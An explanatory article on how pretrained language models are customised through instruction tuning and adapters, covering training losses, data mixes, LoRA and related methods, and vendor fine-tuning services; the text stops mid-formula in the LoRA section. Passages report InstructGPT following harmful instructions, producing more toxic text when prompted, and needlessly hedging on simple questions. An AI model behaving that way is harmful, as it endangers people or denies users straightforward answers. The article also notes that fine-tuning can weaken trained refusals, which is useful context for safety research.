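# Instruction tuning and adapters: how pretrained language models are customised, and what that does to their abilities and safety

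## What is a pretrained language model, and how can it be customised?

A pretrained language model, or base model, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant. Instruction tuning makes it a better one by training it further on a much smaller collection of instructions paired with good answers. An adapter is a small set of extra trainable numbers that alters what a model does without changing the original model. Companies, universities and hobbyists use both methods to fit models to their own purposes, such as writing in a firm's house style or using specialised medical vocabulary. Both methods can also have unintended effects, including changing how readily the model refuses dangerous requests.

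### Tokens, weights and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text. A short, common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. A token averages about 3.5 characters of English for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

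The model's output depends on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model with 975 billion weights. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights, which would fill about two terabytes at two bytes each.

Pretraining sets the model's weights in a loop. The training program takes a stretch of real text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it a little that way. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling this way on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Fine-tuning is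 further training on a different, much smaller dataset. It uses the same loop, sometimes with a different quantity to optimise or with most of the weights fixed.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model first looks up a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each token. Those vectors then travel up the stack. Researchers call the vector at a given position the residual stream, because no layer replaces it: each layer adds something to it and passes it on. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer makes two additions to the stream h:

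- h ← h + Attention(h, earlier positions)
- h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention carries information from one position to another. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix maps the sum back into the stream. In "Marie filled the kettle because she", attention can carry information from the position of "Marie" to the position of "she".

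The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. One matrix widens the vector, a simple non-linear function suppresses some of its entries, and a second matrix restores its original width. In most models, these blocks hold the majority of the weights. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer has many MLP blocks but runs only a few for each token, so 41 billion of its 975 billion weights are active at a time. After the last layer, another matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities. Adapters usually attach to the matrices inside attention and the MLP blocks, while researchers studying how fine-tuning changes a model internally mostly examine the residual stream.

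### The order of training

A base model may well respond to a question with more questions, because questions in its training text often came in lists. Anthropic writes that pretrained models "are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions". Developers therefore add further stages of training, usually in the same order.

Developers usually start with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in which each example pairs an input with an answer to imitate. The loss normally counts only the answer's tokens. Preference training comes next. People or another model rank two or more answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler version that trains the model directly on pairs of ranked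 answers. Developers now also add reinforcement learning in which a program scores the model's own attempts at a task, for example by checking whether its code passes tests. Training then favours the attempts that scored well. This order is customary, but developers often blend and repeat the stages. At some point they also train the model to refuse certain requests, and the result of all this training is an aligned chat model.

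Customisers almost never repeat pretraining, but they can now repeat any of the later stages. Google Cloud, which lets customers tune its Gemini models, gives typical dataset sizes of hundreds to thousands of labelled examples for supervised fine-tuning and about as many pairs for preference tuning. Reinforcement learning can use as few as a few dozen prompts, with up to 16 weighted functions to score the answers. A thousand examples of 500 tokens each contain half a million tokens, and Inkling's pretraining used ninety million times as many. The customiser therefore inherits nearly all of the model's abilities, along with the developer's safety training, which the customiser usually lacks the data to repeat.

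### Four ways to customise a model

Suppose an insurer wants a model to answer customers' questions about its policies. The cheapest option is prompting, in which staff write instructions and perhaps a few sample answers, and a program places this text before every customer's question. The model is the same one that everyone else uses. The drawback is that it has to process the whole prompt each time. Google Cloud lists shorter prompts, which reduce cost and delay, among the benefits of tuning.

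With retrieval (often called "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG), the insurer keeps its policy documents in a searchable store. For each question, a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so when a policy changes, the insurer can edit the document without retraining the model.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The insurer ends up with a complete second model, which for a model of Inkling's size means another two terabytes to store and load onto expensive hardware. However, Google Cloud says full fine-tuning has the potential for higher quality on highly complex tasks.

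Adapter tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a weight matrix. The resulting files are tens of megabytes, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, though adapters for the largest models are bigger. One server can hold a single copy of the model and swap adapters as requests come in, using an insurer's adapter for one request and a law firm's for the next.

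| Method | What the customiser stores | What changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A text | The input only | Delete the text |
| Retrieval | Documents and a search index | The input only | Remove or correct the documents |
| Full fine-tuning | A complete new set of weights | Potentially every weight | Return to a saved copy of the original |
| Adapter | A small file of added weights | The computation; the original weights stay frozen | Detach the file |

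The last column makes the two training methods look a little easier to undo than they are. Deleting a document from a retrieval store removes only that document, but a single training example can't be deleted from a model in the same way, because its influence spreads over all the weights that training changed. An insurer that finds fifty bad answers in its training data can discard the adapter, but it has to train again to keep the benefit of the good answers. A customiser who fully fine-tuned a model without keeping a copy of the original can't count on recovering it by training in the opposite direction.

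Suppliers give fairly consistent advice on which method to choose. Google Cloud tells customers to begin with prompting and to fine-tune if errors keep recurring. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, recommends prompting for tone and format, retrieval for missing knowledge of a field, and fine-tuning when the model must show a new behaviour consistently. For example, Thinking Machines Lab wanted a version of Inkling that never uses the letter "e", which it says prompting alone cannot reliably achieve. Inkling, running as a coding agent, wrote the training data and the fine-tuning job, ran the job and loaded the new weights. The tuned model then wrote without the letter. The methods can also be combined, because a fine-tuned model still takes a prompt, which can contain retrieved passages.

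### Starting from a base model or from a chat model

The choice of which model to fine-tune matters a great deal for safety. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* recommends base models only for people doing research or running all of post-training (everything after pretraining) themselves. For a particular task or field, it recommends a model that has already been post-trained.

A customiser who starts from a base model has no trained refusals to damage. The finished model's behaviour will depend on the customiser's data and on what the model learned in pretraining. Starting from an aligned chat model is easier, since it already answers questions and declines some of them, but the new training then acts on weights that also encode the refusals. Ordinary training does nothing to protect those refusals, because the loss measures only how well the model reproduces the customiser's examples.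 If the examples contain no dangerous requests, the loss doesn't measure how the model would respond to one. Most of the safety questions about customisation concern aligned chat models, which are also the usual starting point in commerce.

Researchers nearly always use "base model" to mean a model that has had only pretraining, but cloud companies often use it for whatever model a customer starts from. For example, when OpenAI refers to the base model under a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, it means GPT-4.1 itself, an aligned chat model that has already had all its post-training.

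### Who can customise what in December 2026

Anyone with access to a model can prompt it and add retrieval. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or permission from whoever holds them, and that permission has become harder to get for the leading closed models.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in steps. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it stopped new training jobs for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each, that date is 14 January 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date. It suggests GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Customers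 can reuse their prompts, documents and training examples with a new model, but not the tuned weights, which work only with the old one.

Google, by contrast, has extended fine-tuning to more of its models. Supervised fine-tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. All four belong to the lighter Flash and Flash Lite lines. The detailed entries announcing the newer Gemini 4 models do not list tuning as a feature. Customers get an adapter but never see the model's weights. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes "adapter size" among the settings and recommends supplying at least 100 to 500 examples.

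Anthropic's programming interface offers no fine-tuning, though its glossary invites interested customers to ask about it. Customers could previously tune a Claude model through Amazon. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced tuning of Anthropic's smallest Claude 3 model, and at the time Bedrock was the only fully managed service for tuning any Claude model. That route appears to have closed. As of July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku in the Oregon region was still the only Claude entry in the list of tunable models in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. But the model had entered "Legacy" status there on 10 March, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* rules out new fine-tuning jobs on Legacy models. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model's availability ended in Oregon on 10 September and was due to end in Canada, the last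 region, on 27 November. Neither company seems to have announced the end of Claude tuning, so this conclusion is inferred from the list and the lifecycle rules. The same rules exclude every Llama model on that list, which leaves Amazon's own models, chiefly the Nova family.

Open-weight models are the large exception to this. Anyone with enough hardware can download one and train it without asking, and companies now sell training as a service to everyone else. With Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, for example, the customer writes an ordinary program and controls the data and training procedure, while Tinker supplies the machines. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions that the program can call: they generate text from the model, compute how the weights should change, apply the change and save the result. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, which let many customers'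 runs share the same processors, as InfoQ (2025) explained at its launch. It opened with 14 text-only models and has since added more than 20, from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, including Inkling, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Chinese models such as Kimi and DeepSeek.

Other suppliers offer a choice of method. Fireworks AI offers LoRA or full-parameter training, depending on the model, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists both for models such as Llama 3.1. Amazon's SageMaker, a separate service from Bedrock, added twelve open-weight models in March 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). One of them was gpt-oss-120b, so customers can still tune an OpenAI model on Amazon's machines after OpenAI ends its own fine-tuning service.

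Users who want this freedom give up some general ability. Thinking Machines Lab concedes that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed. It also reports that its business customers have trained custom models that beat frontier models on the customers' own tasks. This is plausible for narrow work, but the claim comes from the company selling the training.

Another advantage of open weights is that nobody can recall them, which matters as much for research as for business. When a cloud service drops a Llama model, the copies on other people's disks still work, and so do the adapters made for them. Some of the best-known safety experiments on fine-tuning used GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and after January outside researchers will have no ordinary way to repeat them.

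## How does instruction tuning turn a text predictor into an assistant?

Instruction tuning uses the same training loop as pretraining but different text. Developers replace web documents with requests and good answers, formatted as conversations. The model still predicts text, but it now predicts conversations in which one party reliably answers the other.

### The training procedure

A developer first collects instructions and an answer to each. People may write both, or the instructions may come from real users and the answers from an existing model. The developer then wraps every pair in a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens. A typical template has one marker before the instruction to open the user's turn, another before the answer to open the assistant's turn, and a third after the answer to end the turn. When someone later uses the model, a program puts their message into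 the same template, stopping after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

The choice of markers is arbitrary, though it has some effect on results. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, compared five templates on an early version of their training data, and the average benchmark score ranged from 51.6 to 53.0. The best template replaced the newline after each assistant message with an end-of-text token. They chose a template that scored 52.8 because the top-scoring one would have complicated later training stages.

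Once the data are in the template, the program computes the loss. If I is the instruction and C₁ to Cₙ are the n tokens of the answer, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log P(Cⱼ | I, C₁, …, Cⱼ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the answer's tokens. This is the cross-entropy loss of pretraining with the instruction masked, which means that the instruction's tokens add nothing to the total, though they still influence the answer through attention. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), on an Arabic-centred assistant, gives a practical reason for the mask, which is to avoid penalising short responses.

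Suppose an insurer's data include the question "Does my policy cover a burst pipe?" with the answer "Yes." The answer's three tokens are "Yes", the full stop and the marker that ends the turn. Suppose the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8.

| Answer token | Probability p | Loss (−ln p) | Upward push (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Full stop | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
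| End of turn | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The mean loss is about 0.77. The model computes each probability from the scores it gives to all the tokens in its vocabulary. The last column comes from the slope of a token's loss with respect to the correct token's score, which is p − 1. A gradient step moves against this slope, so it raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p. It lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. Here the full stop gets the strongest push, and the step mostly lowers the scores of tokens the model had favoured instead, such as a comma leading into a longer sentence. If the step raised the three probabilities to 0.55, 0.32 and 0.82, the mean loss would fall to about 0.65.

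However, the program can't set these scores directly. It changes weights that the model also uses for every other prompt. Over thousands of examples, the changes that favour particular words partly cancel out, since the right answer is "Yes" in one example and "No" in another. The changes that all the examples share add up, and these favour starting an answer after the assistant's marker, keeping to the question and ending the turn. This is probably why a model learns the habit of answering much faster than it learns any particular fact.

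The way a program averages the loss also matters. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 10 tokens and another of 1,000. If every token counts equally, the long answer supplies 99% of the tokens in the average. If the program first averages within each answer, a token in the short answer has 100 times the weight of a token in the long one. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used software library could switch between these weightings depending on how it divided up a batch. They noticed this because their models scored worse than models trained with other software. They chose to count every token equally, which generally gave better results.

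A full run of instruction tuning is short compared with pretraining. Lambert and colleagues trained on 939,344 examples twice, in batches of 128, for roughly 14,700 updates. This took six hours on 32 processors for a model with 8 billion weights.

### Training on the instructions as well

Masking the instruction is a convention, and training on some datasets works better without it. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's base model Llama-2-7B on seven datasets, with and without masking. Without masking, the loss covered the instruction and the answer but not the template's markers. When the model was trained on a set of about 3,000 examples, its average score over 18 standard language tasks was 46.6 with masking and 49.0 without.

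They also used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. On one dataset of 13,533 examples, the share of wins rose from 4.4% to 9.8%, still far below the 79% achieved by Meta's own chat version of the same model.

The variant helped most when instructions were long and answers short, and when there were few examples. Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A short answer has few tokens to learn from, so the model soon starts to memorise them, and the instruction's tokens give it something else to fit. They tested this on LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples. Training on the instructions slightly raised the loss on LIMA's own answers (1.45 against 1.37 without it) and lowered the loss on answers from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32), as one would expect if the variant reduces memorisation. Yet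 the win rate on AlpacaEval hardly changed (32.9% against 33.1%), so a lower loss on new text doesn't guarantee answers that a judge prefers.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives instruction tokens and answer tokens separate, adjustable weights in the training loss. Shi and colleagues don't propose this variant as a replacement for ordinary instruction tuning, which sets the two weights to 0 and 1 respectively.

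### The same prompt before and after

The best-known demonstration of the change comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, a family of tuned versions of the base model GPT-3. OpenAI asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." and then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's reply began "People went to the moon".

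GPT-3 also copied the words "in a few sentences" into one of its own requests. A text predictor treats such a phrase as part of a pattern to continue. Human raters found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints on its answer, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. Instruction tuning also teaches the model to stop. A base model's training text includes the ends of documents but not the ends of an assistant's turns, so the model may keep generating text until a program stops it. In instruction tuning, an end marker follows every answer, and the loss counts that marker like any other answer token.

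A model that has learned to follow instructions in general will also follow harmful ones, unless its training data includes examples of declining them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that, in most cases, InstructGPT followed the user's instruction even when that could lead to harm. When they prompted it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. OpenAI described reliable refusal at the time as an open research problem.

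### Early experiments with people's tasks and answers

The first large experiments on instruction tuning studied transfer between tasks and had little to do with chat. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started with a base model of 137 billion weights. They took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment and reading comprehension, and rewrote the examples as plain-language instructions, with about ten wordings per dataset. They then grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and tested the model on each cluster after training it only on the others. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 (175 billion weights) on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model's prompt included worked examples. Holding out whole clusters was important because it ensured that FLAN had not been tuned on a near-identical task.

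Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, reached a similar result with T0, a much smaller model with 11 billion weights. Contributors wrote many differently worded prompts for each dataset. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task it had not trained on.

FLAN and T0 used tasks that researchers had designed to be easy to score. Ouyang and colleagues instead began with prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's programming interface. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors themselves, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on these answers. OpenAI then produced InstructGPT by applying RLHF, using the contractors' rankings of model answers to a further set of prompts. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, raters preferred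 the outputs of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt also included worked examples.

The result for the small model shows the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though people often cite it as evidence for instruction tuning. In the ratings, plain GPT-3 came last. A well-written prompt improved its ratings, supervised fine-tuning improved them further, and reinforcement learning improved them again. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounted for a good part of the improvement, and it took relatively little computation. For the largest model, it used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

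Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection, and separately did the same with T0's. Raters judged both models about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and worse than the model tuned on the contractors' 13,000 demonstrations. This is probably because the academic datasets consisted largely of classification and question answering, while about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing. Training on many tasks did help with new tasks, but mostly those of the same general sort.

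InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and could answer questions about programs, even though more than 96% of its training data was in English and little of it involved code. Ouyang and colleagues report these observations qualitatively, without success rates.

They also found that the loss was a poor guide to when to stop training. The loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the data, but they trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. Lambert and colleagues, who had far more data and measured success differently, later found no benefit beyond two passes.

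### Answers written by another model

Contractors are slow and expensive, so researchers soon tried having models write the data. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) began with 175 tasks written by people. The researchers prompted GPT-3 with a few tasks at a time to generate new instructions, then inputs and answers for them. A filter discarded instructions that were too similar to ones already in the pool and added the rest, which could then be used in later prompts. This produced about 52,000 instructions. Tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on a large collection of unseen tasks by 33 percentage points, roughly to the level of an early InstructGPT model. Since GPT-3 had written the answers itself, the tuning can hardly have given it new knowledge and must mostly have made it better at using what it had.

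In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University released Alpaca, which they made with a simplified version of this method. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a stronger model descended from InstructGPT, wrote both the instructions and the answers. Generating the 52,002 examples cost less than $500, and using them to tune LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison by the team's own members, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Many similar projects followed, and some people concluded that anyone could copy a leading model's abilities for a few hundred dollars.

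Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the tuned models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving showed that the tuned models closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. Adding more data of the same broad kind didn't help much.

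The models had learned ChatGPT's manner. Their answers were fluent, confident and well organised, which raters who did not check the facts could easily mistake for competence. The models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution about toxic content. Imitation data collected for a specific task could bring real improvements, since training on ChatGPT's answers to trivia questions raised scores on a trivia benchmark. Starting from a better base model also helped, and the researchers considered this the more promising route. The models were small by later standards, and the training answers contained little written-out reasoning. More recent work, including the Olmo 3 results below, has partly changed these conclusions.

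### Two open recipes

Leading companies rarely publish their instruction data, so the best-documented recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Lambert and colleagues used its Tülu 3 data to tune Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the recipe transferred easily to the institute's own base models. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues more than doubled the amount of data.

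| Kind of data | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 146,852 (16%) | 446,440 (21%) |
| Maths | 334,252 (36%) | 269,937 (13%) |
| Coding | 142,275 (15%) | 328,614 (15%) |
| Puzzles and checkable reasoning | none | 470,454 (22%) |
| Tool use | none | 227,579 (11%) |
| Safety and declining requests | 110,983 (12%) | 110,295 (5%) |
| Languages other than English | 100,000 (11%) | 99,987 (5%) |
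| Science | 10,000 (1%) | 103,825 (5%) |
| Older language tasks and tables | 94,982 (10%) | 94,981 (4%) |
| Total | 939,344 | 2,152,112 |

The older language tasks come mostly from a later edition of the FLAN collection. FLAN was all of the training data in 2021 and is now about 4% of the mix. The largest single source of chat is WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Even the most open recipes depend heavily on the output of closed models. To fill gaps, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write new problems from the points of view of about 250,000 invented people, because a model given the same request repeatedly tends to repeat itself. They kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and had GPT-4o write most of the others. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer ones by GPT-4.1.

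Much of the remaining work is removing data. Lambert and colleagues dropped sources with unclear licences, empty answers, and answers that mentioned other models or their developers, which might lead a model to misreport who made it. They also searched for training prompts that overlapped with their benchmarks, counting a match when more than half of a test question's tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also appeared in the prompt. They removed 11.3% of one popular maths dataset this way. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also ran the code in some answers to see whether it worked, and removed requests that the model could not fulfil, such as those for images.

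To find out what each part contributed, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-weight model several times, leaving out a different part each time.

- Without WildChat, the share of wins on AlpacaEval fell from 12.4% to 7.5%.
- Without the maths data, the score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1.
- Without the data written from invented points of view, the score on IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as "write exactly three paragraphs".
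- Without the safety data, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 and most other scores barely moved.

Each part mainly improved the skill it targeted, but the Olmo experiments suggest that adding data for one skill can weaken others. Ettinger and colleagues added one kind of data at a time to a base mix of 100,000 examples and used each combination to tune an earlier Olmo model. Precise-instruction data raised the IFEval score from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Maths data raised a maths score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered the IFEval score to 54.0. The smaller mix may explain some of this, since each addition made up a large share of the training data. Developers can't predict these effects reliably, so they settle on a mix through repeated trials.

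The base model matters at least as much as the mix. With the same Tülu 3 data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on a benchmark of competition maths, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a slightly smaller base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 49.4. This agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion about starting from a better base model. However, recent base models have often seen instructions already, which complicates the finding. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the later part of Olmo 3's pretraining, so their "base" model was no longer a pure predictor of found text.

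### How the data set length and style

An instruction-tuned model copies the form of its training answers, including their length, and this can greatly affect its performance. Ettinger and colleagues first tuned the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model on about 2.3 million examples, most of which had a long passage of reasoning before the final answer. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written most of the reasoning. The tuned model, Olmo 3 Think, scored 69.6 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for secondary-school students. Imitating these examples taught the model much more than style, although the reasoning data in its pretraining had prepared it to learn from them.

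They then trained the Think model further on the Olmo 3 Instruct mix, from which they had removed the reasoning passages. The model now gave short, direct answers with no trace of the earlier style, and it scored 6.7 on the same examination. It may still have been able to solve the problems. A model that answers almost immediately has little room to work out a solution, and later preference training and reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 44.3. Training on the reasoning data first also helped the short-answer model on other tasks. In a trial with an intermediate version, it averaged 47.8 across ten benchmarks with that earlier training and 44.5 without it.

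Developers sometimes get a style they did not intend. InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes responding that a simple question had no single answer when it clearly had one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their own guidance to raters, which favoured humility. Answers can also get longer during preference training, because judge models tend to rate longer answers higher and larger models tend to write them. For the chat part of their preference data, Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

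Imitation also seems to stop helping eventually, even when the model being imitated is clearly stronger. Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of Olmo 3 Think that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks and tuned it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2. The average fell to 64.5, and all ten scores dropped. The researchers suspect that these answers were worse than the ones the model had already learned from, though Qwen3's own higher scores make this hard to confirm. The same answers were still useful for preference training. When the researchers paired each one with a much worse answer from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the better one, the average rose to 72.9.

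## How does an adapter change a model whose own weights stay frozen?

Instruction tuning determines what text a model learns from and how the loss is computed, but not which weights may change. An adapter adds a small computation, usually to every layer, and training changes only the weights of that computation. Because each layer passes its output to the next, a small addition in an early layer can change what every later layer computes.

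While an adapter is attached, the model may respond differently to any input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, even though its original weights are frozen.

Adapters of every kind are trained in much the same way. The ordinary training loop backpropagates the loss through the frozen layers but updates only the adapter's weights. Most designs initialise the adapter to have little or no effect, so that training starts from the existing model's behaviour.

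### Small layers inserted into the stack

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, added small new layers to BERT, an early transformer from Google. If h is the vector of width d that comes out of an attention or MLP block, the new layer computes

h ← h + W_up f(W_down h)

The matrix W_down shrinks the vector to a much smaller width m, f is a simple non-linear function, and W_up restores the width d. The design is called a bottleneck adapter because of this narrow middle. Each transformer layer gets two adapters, one after attention and one after the MLP, each just before that block's output is added to the residual stream. Including biases, the constants added after each matrix multiplication, one adapter has 2md + d + m weights. With d = 1,024 and m = 64, that is 132,160 weights.

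Houlsby and colleagues started these matrices close to zero, so that each adapter initially passed its input through almost unchanged. When the starting values were too large, the model sometimes failed to train. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the adapters scored 80.0 on average and full fine-tuning scored 80.4. Full fine-tuning needed nine complete models for nine tasks, while one model plus all the additions for the adapter method came to 1.3 times the size of the original.

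Bottleneck adapters slow the model down because they add layers. A graphics processor (GPU) does many multiplications at once, but it can't start on a layer until the previous one has finished. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues measured the slowdown on GPT-2 Medium. For a single short input, two versions of the design raised the processing time from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9 and 25.8. For a batch of 32 longer inputs, the slowdown was only 2% to 3%. The adapter can't be merged into the frozen matrices to recover the lost time, because it has a non-linear function in the middle.

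### Trained prefixes and soft prompts

An ordinary prompt affects the model only through the vectors of its tokens. A customiser can skip the words and train the vectors directly.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) adds trainable numbers only at the input. It places a short run of trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, before the vectors of the user's tokens. The soft prompt's vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary. For the 11-billion-weight version of Google's T5 model, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. Soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on a standard set of eight language tasks with this model, but did worse than full fine-tuning with smaller ones.

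Prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang (2021) introduced in *Prefix-Tuning*, supplies trained vectors at every layer. For position i, the model's internal state is

- h_i = P[i], a trained value, if i is in the prefix
- h_i = the model's usual computation from the token at i and all earlier states, otherwise

In a GPT-style model, the prefix states are the keys and values used in attention, so real tokens attend to keys and values that don't come from any text. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang had a small neural network generate it during training, then kept only the finished prefix. With 0.1% as many trained weights as full fine-tuning, the method did about as well at turning tables into sentences. It did worse at summarising news articles, scoring 35.05 against full fine-tuning's 37.25 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries.

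Both methods use up positions that could otherwise hold text, and both can be hard to train. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3's performance dropped significantly with more than 256 trained vectors at the input, or more than 32 at each layer. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), Liu, Tam and colleagues couldn't get reasonable accuracy from soft prompts, despite trying various settings. They suspected that their results differed from those of Lester and colleagues because they used a different model and different datasets.

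### Rescaling what the model already computes

Liu and colleagues proposed a method called (IA)³, which adds no new layers or positions. It multiplies some of the model's internal values by trained numbers. Each layer gets three trained vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry:

- Attention: softmax(Q(l_k ⊙ Kᵀ)/√d_k)(l_v ⊙ V)
- MLP: (l_ff ⊙ f(W₁x))W₂

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d_k is the width of a key, and softmax turns scores into shares. Every entry in the three learned vectors starts at 1, which changes nothing. If training moves an entry to 2, the number it multiplies doubles, and an entry of 0 removes that number. The method can only scale existing numbers or flip their sign.

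After training, the vectors can be merged into the model's weights. Because l ⊙ Wx = (l ⊙ W)x, a program can multiply each row of the key matrix by the matching entry of l_k once and then discard l_k. In the MLP, the rescaling comes after the non-linear function, so the program merges l_ff into the second matrix.

Liu and colleagues tested (IA)³ on the 3-billion-weight version of T0, with 20 to 70 training examples per task. Of the adapter methods they compared, only (IA)³ beat full fine-tuning. They then combined it with two added loss terms and preliminary training of the vectors. With this combination, the 11-billion-weight T0 reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. The trained vectors took up 4.2 megabytes. All these tasks involved choosing among fixed answers, so the results give little evidence of how well the method works for writing.

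### How LoRA works

LoRA, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced at Microsoft, has largely displaced these alternatives. It takes a frozen weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and uses in its place

W′ = W + γBA

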